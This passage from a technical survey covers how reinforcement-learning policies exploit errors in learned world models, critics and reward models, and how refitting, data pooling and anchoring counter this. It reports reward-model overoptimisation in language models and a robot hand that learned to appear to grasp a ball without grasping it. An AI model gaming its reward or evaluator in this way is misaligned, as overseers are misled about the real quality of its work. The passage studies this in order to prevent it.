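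The third scheme follows the same logic as a fast critic with a slow actor, and the leader-follower theory mentioned earlier for critics also covers it. The fourth swaps the roles within that theory, so the model changes slowly and the policy adapts fully to each version of it. Its success is more surprising, because long training against one model gives the policy plenty of time to exploit that model's errors. The scheme seems to work because the resulting policy then runs in the real environment, and its failures stay in the data permanently.

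These experiments don't show that a policy can train without limit. "Long training" meant 25 policy updates per model, compared with 4 in the slow-policy scheme. The slow-model scheme also collected more real data each time, about 20 episodes instead of 5 on most of these tasks. It therefore made 1.25 policy updates per real episode, against 0.8 for the slow-policy scheme, so the two differ mainly in how they group the updates. Both also limited the size of each update and trained the policy in an ensemble of four models. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried up to 60 updates per model and chose 25 as a compromise between performance and computing time, but they don't report the results of the longer runs.

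With regular refits, long rollouts became usable. Both successful schemes used rollouts of up to 500 steps on the standard hopper, whereas MBPO had done best with at most 15, and the slow-policy scheme needed only about half as much real data as MBPO. The comparison is inexact because it relies on MBPO's published learning curves and because Rajeswaran and colleagues added the robot's velocity to the hopper's state. On the claw task, the model's long-range predictions of the valve's angle were off by only about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. The predictions were also better when the policy reacted to the simulated states than when the model replayed a fixed sequence of real actions, which suggests that the policy was steering towards states the model predicted well.

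The better scheme depends on what might change. When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of the robot arm's forearm halfway through training, the slow-policy scheme recovered sooner, because its buffer held only the latest 2,500 steps and soon contained no data from the old arm. When they instead moved the targets to a different region, the slow-model scheme recovered sooner, because training on pooled data had made its model more broadly accurate.

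### Why pooling the data works

The argument for pooling is older. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the case where an engineer fits a model once, on exploration data, and then trains a policy in it. Written for rewards instead of costs, their bound says that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

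$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the return that $\hat\pi$ loses in the model because its training is incomplete, $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the exploration data, and $H$ is a constant that grows with the reward range and the discount factor. The mismatch factor $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often the exploration data contain it.

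If one exploration step in 10,000 is a reckless landing and the learned policy lands that way once every ten steps, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 1,000. An error about that landing barely changes the model's average error on the exploration data, but it affects a tenth of the policy's steps. If the exploration data contain no such landing, the bound is infinite. Ross and Bagnell point out that this worst case is likely in practice, because a model can badly underestimate the cost of a region where it has little data, and the policy then learns to go there.

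Their solution is a loop:

1. Train a policy in the current model.
2. Collect new real data, half by running this policy and half by exploring as before.
3. Add the new data to everything collected so far, refit the model, and repeat.

The bound then becomes

$$\bar\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + c_{\pi'}\,H\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big)$$

and the learned policy's own mismatch has disappeared. The term $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best available model on the pooled data. The term $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the extra error that the successive models made compared with that best model, and it shrinks towards zero as the loop continues. Each policy can exploit a new error, but the error then enters the pool, and every later model has to account for it. Over many rounds, the models' average error on the *next* policy's data therefore approaches the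 best that any single model could have achieved.

This argument requires thorough training of the policy, because any shortfall from incomplete training directly worsens the result. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* later showed that the loop can perform poorly when the method that chooses actions in the model is far from optimal.

The guarantee has other limits. It covers the best policy in the sequence, or a random mixture of all of them, but in general not the last one, so finding the best still requires testing the policies in the real environment. Half of the data must keep coming from exploration, because otherwise the model can lose accuracy on good behaviour that the current policy never shows. And if no available model fits the pooled data well, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ stays large, a lasting error that more rounds won't remove.

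Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing inwards, using 20 random seeds. They compared the loop with a single fit on the same amount of data, for three kinds of exploration. On the hovering task, the loop eventually learned a good policy with all three, while the single fit did so with only one. An earlier method also retrained its model on the policy's flights but used an expert's flights only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model lacked examples of good flying.

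### Refitting on a real robot

Recent work with video models uses the same loop. *VLAW* (2026) refits a video model on a robot's real attempts, including the failures, and mixes in the model's original training data to avoid overfitting to the few new recordings. The WoVR method of Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, refits only once, halfway through training, on the grounds that frequent refits would need constant human supervision of the robot.

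*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen video model with one that kept learning from the robot's latest attempts. Before training in either model, the robot threw a ball into a bucket in 23 of 90 attempts. It succeeded in 24 after about eight hours of training with the frozen model, and in 36 after training with the refitted one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but it could. On a second task, pulling wooden blocks out of a tower, the robot succeeded in 104 of 150 attempts with the refitted model and 97 with the frozen one, a difference that could easily be luck. With the refitted model, it did remove more blocks in a row before failing, an average of 2.6 instead of 1.9.

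Luo and colleagues also checked the video model on a curling game by replaying actions from the policy's own attempts. Refitting reduced the average error in the generated images by about a third. But the refitted model had already trained on these attempts, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would predict new ones.

### A policy that collapsed despite refitting

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes in much more detail a policy and a model that learn side by side. The task is a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The heroes, computer-controlled creatures and 22 towers add up to 206 units on the map. A game ends when one team's base falls or after 6,000 time steps. A single policy controls all five heroes on one team and always plays against the same opponent, a trained policy that comes with the game.

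The learned model tracks every unit's position, health and abilities, and hand-written rules supply a few events such as the arrival of new creatures. The policy trains only inside this model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Real games serve only to retrain the model and test the policy.

The model and the policy both train continuously. A quarter of each model training batch comes from the policy's hundred most recent real games, and a new version of the model is released about every seven minutes. After every policy update, an evaluator plays 60 real games on each side of the map.

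This constant refitting didn't keep the policy stable. In two runs, the policy's wins on one side rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets between them. One run's learning rate was a sixth of the other's, which made each update about a third as large, but its policy collapsed after roughly as many updates. With so few runs, a modest delay could have gone unnoticed, but slowing the policy didn't prevent the collapses.

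Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model gave a reliable warning. The table shows the correlation between various measures and the number of real wins during the slower run's collapse. A correlation of 1 means that a measure rose and fell exactly in line with the wins, and 0 means that it had no linear relation to them.

| Measure | Where | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | model | 0.23 |
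| Experience points | model | 0.29 |
| Own heroes' deaths | model | 0.16 |
| Towers | model | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy's actions | policy | −0.37 |
| Kills | real games | 0.84 |
| Own heroes' deaths | real games | 0.82 |

The policy was learning to stop fighting, so kills, deaths and wins all fell together, and games ran until the time limit. This is why it won more when its heroes died more. The reward included a penalty for dying, and the model overestimated the experience gained from safe activities, so avoiding fights raised the simulated reward. Anyone watching only that reward would have missed the collapse, much as the critic in the earlier worked example rated every move as an improvement.

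### What the model got wrong

Kieto then tested several versions of the model on 100 real games by the final policy that no version had trained on. The model had predicted about the right number of tower falls on its original data, but on these games the version from before the loop predicted 1.79 times the real number. This error favoured the policy, since bringing down towers earns reward. After continuous refitting, the model predicted 1.16 times the real number.

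The other predictions also improved. After 200 simulated steps, the old model misplaced heroes by an average of 22.8 cells on the map, and the refitted one by 9.7. The old model's predictions of the heroes' health were worse than assuming that nothing would change.

To measure the benefit of refitting, Kieto froze the old and refitted models and trained policies in each for 40 updates, with the same recipe and starting policy. The starting policy won 53% of its real games. Policies trained in the old model won 49.0%, and those trained in the refitted model won 58.2%. The difference of 9.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.7. The interval reflects chance in the 600 test games per model, but it doesn't fully account for variation between training runs, of which there were only two per model.

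### Tying the policy to an earlier one

Refitting had made the model better without preventing the collapse. What did prevent it was an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the best policy so far. Kieto's version adds this term to the policy's training loss:

$$0.3 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{anchor}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The KL divergence averages $\log\big(\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)\big)$ over the actions the anchor would choose. It becomes large when the policy almost never takes an action that the anchor takes often. Suppose the anchor attacks half the time in some situation and otherwise retreats. If the new policy attacks 40% of the time, the penalty is only 0.006. If it attacks 5% of the time, the penalty is 0.25, about forty times as much. The policy can therefore make small adjustments with little penalty, but it can't stop attacking without a large one.

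A lower learning rate restricts only the size of each update, as did the update limit in Kurutach and colleagues' swimming-robot experiment, while the anchor limits how far the policy can move overall, however many updates it makes.

A fixed anchor would eventually hold back improvement too, so Kieto lets it move. When a new policy does as well as the anchor in the regular tests, it plays another 300 real games on each side. It becomes the new anchor if it wins at least nine more games than the old one on the side where wins are possible. If wins fall to half of the anchor's in three tests in a row, training restarts from the anchor. These rules address the main limit of Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, which is that the latest policy may not be the best one.

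Another experiment started from the same policy and changed one thing at a time. Making the policy's actions less random had no effect. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and the anchor prevented it. Each variant ran only once, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

With the anchor and without the death penalty, the full loop ran for 69 policy updates without needing a reset. The final policy won 421 of 600 real games, or 70.2%, on starting conditions not used in any earlier decision.

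### How much each change contributed

Kieto also compared one policy from each stage of the project:

| Stage | Real games won |
|---|---|
| Short imagined episodes with the game's own reward | 0% |
| Longer episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| Training on several machines | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience, plus other reward changes | 33.7% |
| Continuous refitting | 53.0% |
| Anchor and no death penalty | 70.2% |

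The biggest step, 28 points, came before any continuous refitting, when Kieto cut the reward for something the model was known to overvalue. If a designer knows what the model overvalues, correcting the reward can evidently remove much of the policy's incentive to exploit the error without making the model more accurate. But these stages were separate experiments that also differed in length and random seed, so the steps between them only roughly indicate the effect of each change.

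The 9.2 points from the frozen-model test are a better estimate of the effect of refitting than the 19 points in the table. Nobody has measured the anchor's effect on the win rate separately. Kieto introduced the anchor into the loop together with the removal of the death penalty, and the 17 points in the last step also include the effect of further training. The full loop finished 12 points above the policies trained in the frozen refitted model. In the full loop, the model kept improving, the anchor moved, and the policy had four times as many processors and more updates. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

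Refitting and anchoring seem to solve different problems. Without an anchor, the policy collapsed even though the model was being continually corrected. In the old frozen model, the same policy recipe led to no improvement in 40 updates. An anchor can keep a policy from getting much worse, but it doesn't provide a direction for improvement, which requires a model that is accurate about the behaviour the policy is trying out.

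The 70.2% applies to one opponent and only to the side of the map that has a large advantage. The opponent wins every game from that side, in less than half the time. On the other side, neither Kieto's policy nor the opponent playing against itself won a single game. Each run of the full loop had only one seed. The final policy was also the best of the 13 that Kieto tested on the reserved games, although a second reserved set gave nearly the same result (69.3% compared with 71.0%).

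The method also used about 46,000 real games, about 38,000 of them only to choose between policies. Playing that many is practical in a fast computer game but not on a physical robot. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few real games per update could replace most of these tests. This might work for the collapse seen here, but it could miss a policy that fails in another way and loses while its kills and deaths stay steady.

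Refitting also left some errors in place. In the final model, heroes still died less than half as often as in the real game, and stuns, which briefly disable an enemy, were about a sixth as common. The final policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed, and it stunned enemies before only 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the opponent. Kieto concludes that the policy never learned the parts of the game that its model couldn't represent. That is plausible, but the policy already played much the same way before the loop began, and no one has yet corrected these parts of the model to see whether the policy changes. By the end, the model had nearly 7,500 of the policy's own games to learn from, so more of the same data probably wouldn't fix these errors.

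## What happens when the evaluator is never corrected?

Refitting works because the policy's failures end up in the training data. Without new data, an evaluator's error about an untried action persists. Experiments with fixed datasets and frozen evaluators therefore help show how much of the damage comes from lag and how much from missing or wrong data.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from recordings of another policy and never acts in the environment. Its critic still trains, but if the recordings contain no landing with full torque on the foot, more updates can't correct the critic's estimate for that action. They only spread the error to earlier states through the Bellman targets. Delaying the actor doesn't help either, because a slow actor ends up at the same spurious peak as a fast one, as the earlier worked example showed.

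Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem *extrapolation error*. They trained DDPG agents on the hopper without letting them act, using three sources of data:

- all the steps that another DDPG agent had recorded over a million time steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety
- the steps of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so that both trained on the same growing buffer
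- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

The agents that couldn't act had value estimates that were unstable or diverged, and they did much worse than the agents that had collected the data. When trained on the expert's recordings, the agent soon moved away from the expert's actions towards ones that its critic overrated.

The second test is the most informative about lag. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so a difference in update ratio can't explain why the passive one did worse in every trial. But only the active agent's mistakes entered the buffer, so the passive agent's critic might never be trained on the outcome of the torque it rated highest.

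*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeated this comparison on 57 Atari games with a version of DQN, which has no separate actor to delay. The passive agent again generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for its active twin. But overestimation was strong and growing in only about 12 of the games, so a lack of feedback can also hurt learning in other ways.

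*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows how far an unrestrained actor could go. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest size the environment allows, but the actions that the trained critic rated highest were almost always at that limit. For a hopper, this would mean running its motors at full torque. Layer normalisation, which limits overestimation in many online experiments, didn't change this.

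The usual remedies restrict which actions the actor can choose rather than how fast it learns. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two: keeping the actor close to recorded actions, and training the critic to give unsupported actions lower values. Fujimoto and colleagues took the first approach with BCQ, in which a generative network proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one its critic rates highest. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data on every task they tried, and its value estimates stayed stable. However, the agent can't discover a good action that is very different from anything in the recordings.

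### A frozen model of human preferences

Developers of language models often use a reward model in place of human judges. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response $y_1$ a higher score than the other, $y_2$. The standard assumption is that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then trains to earn high scores. In the simplest version, all the comparisons come from the model as it was before this training, and the reward model stays frozen.

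Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage done by optimising against a reward model that is never corrected. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

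The true reward first rose and then fell while the score the policy was optimising kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. A larger reward model had a smaller $\beta$, so the reward peaked later and higher, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

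This curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. At twice that distance, 61% of the peak gain remains, and at 2.7 times that distance, none does. Since $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, these multiples also apply approximately to training time.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its initial version. At any given distance, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This suggests the harm depends on how far the policy has moved, not on how quickly it got there, although they warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

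*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. A fixed set of comparisons can therefore be enough to produce the decline, even when there is no reward model to freeze.

### What retraining on new outputs adds

If the decline comes from the policy leaving the reward model's training data behind, new comparisons of its current outputs should help. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict by how much. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final reward is

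$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

At the distance where a single reward model would give its best result, two reward models would give 1.7 times the gain and four would give 2.4 times. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each additional reward model helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short stages, and they didn't test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of its answers, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The policy then trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps, and the same gold model judged the results.

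The best version trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

By the fourth round, this reward model had four times as many comparisons as in the first, so some of the improvement may have come from the amount of data. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, especially once the policy had moved far from its original state. The first-round policies eventually fell below zero on the gold score, while the later ones stayed above it. The number of comparisons and the length of training were the same, so the difference seems to come from the source of the data.

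An experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of lag from those of missing data. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, critiqued the stories and scored them out of 100, and these scores served as the true measure of quality. The reward model was a copy of Qwen3-8B that learned to reproduce the critiques and scores.

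Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points. The policy achieved the same improvement with a reward model that learned from 20,000 graded stories at the start and another 10,000 every 800 training steps. Updating the reward model every 500 steps with 1,500 to 4,500 new grades produced about 80% of that improvement.

They then froze the reward models from successive rounds and trained a new policy from the beginning against each one. The first reward model, which had seen only the original policy's stories, didn't lead to the full improvement, but those from the second and third rounds did, even while frozen. All of the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but the later ones remained more accurate after several hundred steps of optimisation.

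A frozen evaluator can therefore be good enough if its training data already cover the kind of behaviour the policy will learn. The later reward models were also trained on more grades in total, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. But Jiang and colleagues held the number of added recordings equal when they compared video models, and their results also suggested that coverage matters.

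A reward model for a deployed product can become outdated quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that was retrained repeatedly. The reward models predicted preferences in later batches of conversations with only about 50–60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch improved once the reward model had trained on data from it. New labels therefore helped with prediction, but this result doesn't show how much they improved the chat model.

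### How often is often enough?

The right interval between refreshes depends on how long the reward model stays accurate under optimisation. Ye and Benton also trained a version that predicted only the expert's scores, without the critiques, using as many grades as their most thorough schedule. Every refresh brought this version back into agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the policy was overoptimising it again within 200 steps. The version that learned from critiques could go 800 steps between refreshes.

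*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared much shorter intervals using a 9-billion-parameter language model. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices and judged the final responses. One method collected all its choices on responses from the original policy. Another switched to the latest policy's responses after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, each time retraining the reward model and the policy from their starting points. A third updated both after every batch.

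Both refreshed methods clearly beat the fixed one with the same number of choices. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval, because the third method also used different rules for selecting responses and updating the policy.

Even with fresh labels after every batch, earlier versions of the third method improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but adding a small positive number to every training signal fixed it and gave better results than the lower rate did. This addition made the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response it had just sampled. Since it didn't involve better labels or more frequent updates, an outdated reward model probably wasn't the main cause of the collapse.

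Retraining the reward model too often can make matters worse, but retraining can also help, even without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained the reward model on old comparisons, using importance weighting to give more weight to those whose responses were more likely under the current policy. On a summarisation task, a gold model preferred their policy's summaries to the reference summaries 71.4% of the time after two stages and 73.6% after three, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

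Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples worked better than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function was the cause, because they reset it whenever the reward model changed, and its estimates were poor just after each reset.

Their gains are weak evidence that correcting the reward model was what helped. They had weakened the weights so much that a pair of responses a million times more likely under the new policy counted at most 1.4% more. At each stage, the method also moved the reference point for the penalty on policy changes. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

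New responses seem to matter beyond the effect of changing the reference. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested repeated rounds of training that updated the reference but kept the same dataset. The resulting policies did worse than those trained in rounds with improved responses.

### When the policy can't recover

A policy that has already exploited an evaluator may not recover when the evaluator is corrected. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy in each round instead of restarting, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of randomness during long optimisation, which narrowed the policy's responses so much that it rarely tried the ones a better reward model would have rewarded. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights helped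 on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

The timing of an evaluator refresh therefore matters. A hopper that learns a reckless landing can unlearn it if the actor still varies its torques enough to find a better one. If the policy has become almost deterministic, it produces few alternatives for an accurate evaluator to reward. Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem, but it discards what the policy has learned and requires a reward model that stays accurate all the way from the original policy to the final one.

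### Errors that fresh labels repeat

New data remove errors only if the labels are right and the evaluator can learn from them. The second condition failed when Ye and Benton tried to update their reward model through its instructions. Up to four times during training, they gave it a new scoring guide based on the expert's latest critiques. The stories hardly improved after the first revision, and the method recovered at most 35% of the possible gain. The expert's feedback was current, but a new guide couldn't convey enough of it.

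Errors in the labels are harder to detect. In the earlier worked example, an action $a$ is really worth $-a^2/2$. Suppose the labellers are slightly biased and rate it $-a^2/2 + 0.3a$, and the evaluator adds a further error of $0.7a$ because it lacks data. A policy that optimises this evaluator settles at $a = 1$ and loses 0.5. Fresh labels can remove the evaluator's own error, after which the policy settles at $a = 0.3$ and loses 0.045. Retraining more often won't reduce the remaining loss. The labellers would even rate this action 0.045 higher than the best action, $a = 0$.

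Most of the retraining experiments can't detect such a loss, because the same model supplies the labels and scores the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from people who couldn't tell the difference would reinforce the trick.

Random mistakes by labellers are less serious, since they tend to average out over many comparisons. Noise that remains in the reward model doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation is wasted on the noise, but the true reward keeps rising on average. If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, three-quarters of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to the $\alpha$ in their formula,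 which retraining doesn't change. They link the eventual decline in true reward mainly to unfamiliar outputs.

Even when Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, with no learned reward model that could fall behind, long training eventually caused *mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. They had to stop the training by hand. The expert graded each story separately, so its scores probably couldn't reflect how similar the stories were becoming. Correcting this would require a different measure of quality, such as one that compares stories with each other.
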